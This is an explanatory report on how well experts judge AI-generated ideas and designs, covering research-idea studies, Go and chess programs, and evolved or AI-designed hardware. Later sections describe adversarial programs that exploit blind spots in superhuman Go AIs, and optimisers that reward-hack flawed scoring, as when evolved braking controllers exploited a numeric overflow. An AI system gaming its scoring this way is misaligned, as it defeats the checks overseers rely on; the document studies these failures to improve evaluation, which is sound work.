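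A combination may also be unpublished because people tried it and it didn't work. Bao and colleagues' point about unrecorded dead ends applies here, since neither of the two models can distinguish an overlooked idea from an abandoned one. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that published papers omit failed attempts. They add that researchers may have avoided some combinations for ethical or safety reasons, and that a search for unavailable ideas could turn up those combinations.

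### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

The most direct test of whether experts can judge AI ideas is to have people carry out the ideas. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University did this in two stages.

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but all except about 200 per topic were near-duplicates. The system then ranked the ideas. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

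The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. They rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, as 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Many people took the study as evidence that language models had become more creative than experts, at least in this field.

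For the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or AI idea from the first study. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could adjust details such as datasets but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

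| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas, by between 1.0 and 1.8 points more. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 19 human and 24 AI projects, that difference isn't statistically significant, so it's unclear whether the AI ideas were worse. The difference becomes significant on most measures if every review counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

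### Why the scores fell

The scores before and after execution were almost unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. These estimates are imprecise. With 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could be from about −0.48 to 0.32. Even at the top of that range, the first reviews would be a poor guide to which projects would succeed.

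Reviewers' disagreement explains much of this. In the 2024 study, individual overall scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.90, and each idea had about 2.4 reviews. If the reviewers had scored at random, the ideas' average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2. The actual figure was 1.16, so the reviewers agreed about the human ideas no more than they would have by chance. They agreed somewhat more about the AI ideas.

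Random error can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further, though. It raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it produces a one-sided fall only when somebody picks ideas for their high scores, as in the optimizer's curse. Here, a language model or one of the researchers selected the AI ideas before any reviewer saw them, and the assignment to projects was random. The AI ideas that people carried out happened to have scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than AI ideas in general, but that difference is too small to explain the 1.9-point fall in their effectiveness score. The reviewers must have been systematically too generous to the AI proposals.

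The reviewers' comments suggest that, before the experiments, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that if it did, "it would be a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference", while admitting that the method might prove useless. Their overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, and had almost nothing to do with its feasibility. After the experiments, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, weak measures and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had mentioned before.

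However, the reviewers of the human proposals had no results to see either. The AI proposals seem to have been too ambitious. Six of them called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to assess a model's answers, and the researchers replaced this with cheaper automatic scoring. None of the human proposals needed that change. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. But when Si and colleagues removed the six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so overambitious plans explain only part of the difference.

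The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score is the strangest result, because a method doesn't become less original when it fails. Other researchers could have published similar ideas in the meantime, but that should have lowered the human ideas' novelty score too, and it barely moved. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of everything else. Or a method may sound new in a proposal and turn out to be familiar once someone has written the code.

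The people who carried out the AI ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. That could have hurt the results, although reviewers judged both sets of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. The "after" scores are better informed because the reviewers had measurements, but they are still opinions, and they don't show whether anyone later found the methods useful.

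Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones may well have better ideas. The finding about reviewers is less likely to become outdated, because a more capable model can probably also write a more convincing proposal, and experts will still have no results to check it against.

Artiles and colleagues ran a small comparison with newer models. They put the 40 ideas that their raters had read through an automated pipeline that refined each idea, ran experiments and wrote a report. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged the reports. The raters had scored the random combinations slightly above Gemini's ideas, but in this test the random combinations came last by a wide margin and the system's own ideas came first. In a separate check, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. With only ten ideas per method, this is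 weak evidence, but it is consistent with Si and colleagues' result because the experiments revealed a difference that readers had missed.

The pipeline also changed some of the ideas. Two of Claude's ten original ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its ten finished reports were. None of the system's own ideas changed in this way. An overseer who asks an AI system to develop an unusual idea should check that the finished work still contains it.

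### Whether a finding is new

Experiments can show whether an idea works, but not whether someone else had it first. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 copies of Claude searched more than 200,000 genetic sequences for 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim*, 2026). In early October, nobody yet knew what the system does.

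Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, quotes him as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The team had been studying these structures since 2022. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the company had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to a New York Times story republished by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

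The dispute is over whether the Copenhagen team had already found the system and whether their work influenced Claude's search. If they had found it but their work didn't influence the search, Claude rediscovered the system independently. That would be less novel than Anthropic believed, but it would still suggest that the method finds things experts consider worth years of study. An outside reviewer couldn't have settled either question by reading Anthropic's report, because novelty depends on all existing work, and some of that work was in a laboratory's private files.

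Unpublished work can also be useful for testing an AI system. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, researchers asked a system how certain packets of viral-type DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found the answer through years of experiments but hadn't published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA hijacks the tails of different viruses. The idea didn't need to be new, because the researchers were checking it against their earlier experiments. The drawback is that this kind of test only covers ideas that people have already had.

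### More ideas than anyone can test

For other ideas, somebody has to run the experiment, and AI systems produce ideas much faster than people can test them. The system in Si and colleagues' first study generated about 200 distinct ideas on each of its seven topics. At 103 hours per idea, one person working full-time would need about 70 years to carry out all 1,400. Automating experiments can help when the research is done on a computer, as in Artiles and colleagues' pipeline, but it doesn't shorten the time that cells take to grow.

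If AI speeds up generating ideas but not testing them, untested hypotheses will pile up and laboratories will have to choose which to test. A laboratory that starts with the ideas that experts or automated judges rate highest will learn which of those were overrated, but not which of the rejected ideas would have worked. Si and colleagues could compare ratings with results only because they assigned ideas to researchers at random. A laboratory could do something similar by reserving, say, one experiment in ten for an idea drawn at random from the whole backlog, including those its reviewers rated poorly.

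## Go and chess: learning from moves that experts first doubted

Researchers may wait years to find out whether an idea was good, but a game of Go produces a winner in a few hours. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in Seoul. People still cite one move from that match as proof that a machine can be right when experts doubt it.

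### Move 37

The 37th move of the second game was a shoulder hit, in which a player presses an opposing stone diagonally from the side nearer the centre. Players normally do this close to the edge of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth line. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that the program's creative moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, was also puzzled, but by his own account he began to see the point of the move after about ten seconds. The move therefore met only half the definition of an alien solution, since a strong player could soon follow it even though hardly any expert would have proposed it.

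*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That figure measures only how unexpected the move was, and most moves that unlikely are bad. AlphaGo had given the same odds to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one it lost, and the consensus is that this move was a turning point, a member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto. An overseer who vetoed every move that experts couldn't foresee would have blocked move 37, which is the drawback of such a rule.

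It is unclear whether move 37 won the game. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). But *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, cites expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after the move. By the last quarter he had one minute per move, and he seemed to stumble for lack of time before losing at move 211. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead during that phase, and the essay asks who except AlphaGo could settle the disagreement.

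The final score is a good check on a program's play as a whole but a very poor check on any single move, so one result couldn't settle whether the move was good. If a move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, which is a lot for a single stone, a win is only 1.04 times as likely with the move as without it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 9,800 games with the move and as many without.

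AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move as AlphaGo. This is decent evidence for the move, although KataGo learned the game in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors and may share their mistakes.

A program can beat every human and still play incorrect moves. Gobet and Sala (2019) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* that a later version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017, then lost 89–11 to its own successor, AlphaGo Zero. They also describe an earlier false rejection, of a sort. In 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov found a game by the computer Deep Blue so sophisticated that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly twenty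 years.

### What professionals did next

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after KataGo's preferred move, then subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100 to score the player's move. If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance and the player's gives 51%, the player's move scores 97.

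To score each game's novelty, the researchers found the first move at which it differed from every earlier game in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differed at move 10 scored 50.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and superhuman programs became available. Novelty had been slowly declining, because each year's games left fewer sequences untried, but it also rose sharply at that time.

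The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, which Shin and colleagues leave open. Their regression supports the narrower claim that novel moves became almost as good as other moves. Before the programs arrived, a novel move, meaning the first in a game to depart from recorded play, was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves were still about 0.09 points worse.

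Players might simply have memorised the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% improved by a similar amount.
- Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left the record by move 21.
- Players gave better replies even when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.
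- Adding 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the historical record barely changed the jump in novelty.

These tests make it unlikely that players were only repeating whole openings from memory. They are weaker evidence against memorised local patterns, because a Go opening consists largely of separate sequences in the four corners, and two memorised corners can combine into a position that has never occurred before.

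A comparison group strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on both games, describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 moves and found the largest gains early in the game, where uncertainty is highest. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones, according to the review.

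### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there late in its training. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and settles on one. Each position along the way produces thousands of numbers, called activations, inside its neural network. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, **v**, that scores the chosen continuation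 above the rejected ones at every step *t*:

**v** · **z**⁺ₜ > **v** · **z**⁻ₜ,

where **z**⁺ₜ holds the activations for the chosen line and **z**⁻ₜ those for a rejected one. If these are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 3), the weights (1, 0, 0) will do, because they give scores of 2 and 1. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. The method favours lists in which most weights are zero, to leave out anything irrelevant. Each resulting **v** is a candidate concept.

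Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. For each concept, they collected other positions that fitted the same **v**, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

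The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions they used. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages. A concept that passes is rare in human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them, though somebody may still have thought of it.

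Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
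| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because this seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward. One grandmaster called an idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

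### What four grandmasters can show

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. If nobody had learned anything and each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four scores would rise one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues also compared results by concept and found that scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles and a reported standard error of 0.12.

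That standard error looks too small. Whole-number changes with that pattern and average have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero rather than seven, which is still suggestive but much less secure.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the student programs were compared with a group trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They reasonably describe the result as a proof of concept. It suggests that the best human players can learn some machine ideas from examples alone.

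The study is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that could be taught. Plenty of its other knowledge may not be teachable. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas that people lack, or they might store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

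### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

By Elo rating, the best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has ever exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a gap that size means the human should win about one game in 1,600.

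A single number for strength also implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that this can fail badly. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Yet the program loses to human amateurs, because it doesn't play Go well. It wins by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo makes serious blunders quite unlike human mistakes.

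The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. Extra thinking time helped KataGo only partly, as the attacker still won 72% of the games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

Training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general pattern.

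KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, and programs like it had beaten top professionals. These games didn't expose the flaw because strong players don't normally create such positions. If such a position arose in one in a million ordinary games, a test of 10,000 games would have a 1% chance of including it, while an opponent looking for it can reach it nearly every time. Human examiners aren't much more likely to find the flaw, since they tend to look hardest at what people find difficult, and KataGo blunders in positions that a competent amateur can handle.

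The flaw also affects how much weight to give KataGo's other evaluations. It probably makes little difference to Shin and colleagues' averages, because professionals rarely play this way against each other. But several programs share the weakness, so when they agree about a surprising move, their evaluations are not fully independent evidence. The attacker was useful because it had different weaknesses from the programs it tested.

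### Understanding or imitation

In a collection of comments published by Google DeepMind (2017), the professional Zhou Ruiyang said that AlphaGo had made players feel "more free". Four years later Ke Jie complained that seeing the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful to watch", according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now copy the programs' moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches them more than 37% of the time.

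That percentage alone doesn't show much, because good players will often agree with a good program whether or not they have studied it. Shin and colleagues found that professionals' moves matched a program's about 40% of the time over a period that mostly predates the programs, though the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

How players cope once their preparation runs out is more revealing. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled the positions in professional games are. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. The link between two of these is stronger if an extra stone tends to change KataGo's forecast for both. They defined a position's "tension" as the network's largest eigenvalue. Two areas with a link of strength *w* have a tension of *w*, and three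 that are all linked to each other at that strength have a tension of 2*w*. When tension is high, a player can't settle one fight without affecting others.

Tension in professional games was fairly flat from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level, closer to that of the programs. The rise began before AlphaGo, when weaker programs were already improving. General improvement in skill can't easily explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get better.

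But in balanced positions people's error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while the programs compared seem to keep theirs low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than programs do. This conclusion fits Shin and colleagues' results, which cover only the first 60 moves, where study with a program helps most. But it doesn't establish that today's professionals handle the middle game worse than their predecessors did.

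Chess players may have a similar difficulty. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that engines maintain high tension for longer than even the best grandmasters. Its explanation is that people can manage extreme complexity mainly while following memorised lines, and often have to simplify once those run out.

Some players describe the problem themselves. After a series of games against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said, "I simply copied AI moves, which led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses" (quoted by Live in the Future). *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a forum post, argues that people who click through a program's brilliant moves overestimate how much they have learned, and find out only when they can no longer see the answer. These are individual impressions, but they suggest testing how well people play without the program's answers.

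*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that some models can now explain their moves in English and suggests that this could speed up learning. It might, but English explanations mostly made the screeners at MIT Solve agree with the model. A better test of learning is whether players can find good moves in new positions without the program, as the grandmasters had to in the last phase of their experiment. Schut and colleagues say they would need a larger study to draw statistical conclusions.

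## Engineering designs that work, and designs that only pass the test

An engineer can install a circuit that nobody understands, as long as it works, whereas a chess player has to learn to use a machine's idea before benefiting from it. Engineers can usually find out whether a circuit works by measuring it. But the program that designed the circuit was also searching for a high score on some measurement, so there is a risk of reward hacking, where the circuit scores well without doing its job.

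### A circuit with disconnected parts

An evolutionary algorithm randomly changes a population of candidate designs, scores each design, and breeds the next generation mainly from the highest scorers. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson describes using such an algorithm at the University of Sussex to design a circuit on a real chip.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, controlled by 1,800 bits of settings. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the incoming wave, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in under five nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts about 200,000 times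 as long.

To score a candidate, his equipment loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

(1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |,

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones. With both constants equal to 1, a plain connection from input to output earned a small score, because the equipment read the two tones slightly differently. The search then got stuck on that useless answer. Thompson adjusted the constants so that a plain connection scored zero.

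A population of 50 candidate circuits evolved for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. As far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, the final circuit worked perfectly. He then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming its performance, which left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Several of these had no path for a signal to reach the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

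Thompson and a colleague later worked out more of the mechanism. When the incoming wave goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and shows no activity until the wave drops again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output reflects how long the wave was high, so something in the silicon must have changed slowly during that time. They guessed that a stray capacitance was gaining or losing charge, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They did find a likely role for the disconnected cells, which lie on or beside signal paths whose exact delays matter.

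Even this partial explanation was useful. Every cycle of the input resets the circuit to the same state, so trouble is unlikely to build up slowly. An engineer might otherwise worry that such a strange circuit would run well for a month and then start to misbehave, which no five-second test could rule out.

### Why it was tied to one chip

The circuit's timing depended on the physical properties of its silicon, which change with temperature and differ slightly between chips. During evolution the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 23.5°C and 43°C, its output became unsteady. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The design also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

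Popular accounts often leave out that further evolution easily fixed this. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and after 100 more generations there, the population had a perfect circuit again.

Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. That would remove designs that rely on one chip's quirks, but passing wouldn't prove much about other chips. A circuit that fails on 26% of all chips has about a 5% chance of working on ten random ones. A search that tries hundreds of thousands of circuits on the same ten chips would probably find some that work on those ten and few others. A fair test would have to use chips that were not used in the search.

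### An antenna that went into orbit

NASA used an evolutionary algorithm to design hardware that it couldn't repair after launch. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues at its Ames Research Center evolved an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. They scored candidates in a simulator that calculates how a wire of a given shape radiates, then built the best designs and measured them in a test chamber.

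Each satellite carried two antennas. Hornby and colleagues reported in 2006 that a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor had a measured efficiency of 38%, compared with 93% for a pair of evolved ones. Late in the project, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, which required a signal over a wider range of angles. The first evolved antenna no longer met the requirements, so the team changed the scoring and had a new design built and tested in about a month.

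No engineer would have drawn this antenna by hand or could point to the purpose of any single bend. But the physics of wire antennas is well understood, so engineers can use a simulator to predict how even a very odd shape will behave, then check the prediction in a test chamber before launch. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, depended on effects that no available simulator included.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

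Engineers designing a radio chip usually start from a familiar layout and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the area into small squares, or pixels, and uses a program to select which ones to fill with metal. Sengupta said one resulting amplifier looked more like "a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures (quoted in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*).

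*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a chip layout's behaviour from its picture, because a full electromagnetic simulation of each candidate would be too slow. They generated 4,000 random layouts, kept those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target, altered them at random and repeated the process. This produced a design 300 micrometres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. They had some of the designs manufactured, and these performed much as the networks had predicted.

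The group's amplifier in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) is also a real chip. The program designed the metal structure that connects the amplifier to its output, and the chip works from 30 to 94 GHz with a maximum output power of roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts. In a later project, *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), software chooses the circuit as well as the metal structures, and the results again include measurements from manufactured chips.

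Reports differ on how much better these chips are than human designs. Boing Boing reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You says only that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and beat them in some cases. Either result would be impressive, and engineers could achieve it without knowing why the layouts work. Karahan's co-author Uday Khankhoje said the devices went against the usual rules of thumb.

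A similar design from another group now has a partial explanation. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) set out to design a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. The layout has 13 × 13 pixels, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ patterns. They simulated 100,000 random patterns and made 400,000 by rotating and mirroring them. They then trained a network on the results and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a pattern the network predicted would work.

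The network's average error was 3.2% on patterns it hadn't seen. Because of the optimizer's curse, the error on the chosen pattern could be much larger, so measurements of the built filter are better evidence. They closely matched a full simulation. The filter let through at least 92% of the power up to 7 GHz and less than 1% beyond 9.5 GHz.

Zhou and colleagues then moved a tiny glass probe across the filter to map its electric field. At low frequencies, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, with a narrow gap around it and isolated pieces of metal beyond the gap. This structure resembles a transmission line, a standard component, although the program had none to start from. Near the cut-off frequency, the field formed standing waves, and above it most of the energy stayed near the input. The strange-looking design therefore worked partly on familiar principles.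 But this explanation came from mapping the finished filter, and it doesn't show designers which pixels to fill in the next one.

The design targets only covered frequencies up to 10 GHz. Conventional filters of this kind often let signals through again at much higher frequencies, so someone who needs to block 20 GHz would have to measure the filter at that frequency.

Another approach avoids the network's errors by checking each change with a full simulation instead. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes one such method, from the University of Southern California, which produces similar patterns. It takes more computing, and a simulation can still differ from the manufactured chip.

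### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in a simulator

Nobody can build fifty observatories to see which design works best. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, has two L-shaped detectors with arms four kilometres long. Laser beams travel up and down the arms and then recombine. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' lengths by less than the width of a proton, and this change can be detected in the recombined light.

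Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of a detector's lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to try one by one, so they simulated a grid of mirrors and beam splitters whose properties could all vary continuously. A mirror that transmits all the light has no effect, so the program could remove a part by gradually making it transparent. The smallest grid they describe, three cells by three, had up to 187 adjustable numbers.

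Researchers found 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation gravitational-wave detector, in a simulator named Finesse. To make the comparison fair, they first let an optimiser adjust more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so a design needed a better arrangement of parts to win. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, which means it would cover about 69 times the volume of space.

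No one has built any of these designs, and the evidence that they work comes from the same simulator that scored them. Krenn and colleagues took several precautions to stop the search from exploiting the simulator. They limited the mirrors and lasers to realistic values and penalised designs that put too much light through any component. They also calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because with fewer they often got "pathological solutions", which presumably did well at the frequencies tested and badly in between. A follow-up, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), trains a neural network to approximate the Finesse simulator, and its designs depend on that approximation.

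Explanation matters more here because it gives physicists a second way to check the designs. Krenn and colleagues simplified several of them until they could see what each part did. LIGO splits one laser beam between its two arms, but in most of these designs a separate laser feeds each arm from its far side. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, their ordinary light leaves the two outputs with opposite signs, but the gravitational-wave signal leaves both with the same sign. A mirror across one output can then make the unwanted light cancel and the signal add up. Two 36-watt lasers could replace Voyager's single 152-watt laser. A physicist can check this reasoning without running Finesse, although doing so doesn't confirm every number Finesse produces.

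Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes another design, in which light circulates through an extra ring before detection. The team took months to understand it and concluded that it probably used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Rana Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had had the idea, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025). The same article quotes the physicist Aephraim Steinberg, who regards anything new from the AI as something that thousands of people failed to find. If the design does use the Russian principle, people had already found the idea but not used it, which would make the design less novel but no less useful to LIGO.

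### Perfect scores from broken tests

A search that can produce a good antenna can also produce a design that scores well only because of a mistake in the scoring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

In the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft after it catches a cable on landing. The programs had to stop the aircraft without putting too much force on it. Feldt expected this to be hard, so he became suspicious when evolution soon produced nearly perfect scores. He found that the programs were braking so violently that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number wrapped round to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft as a very gentle one. Feldt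 discovered this before anyone built the system.

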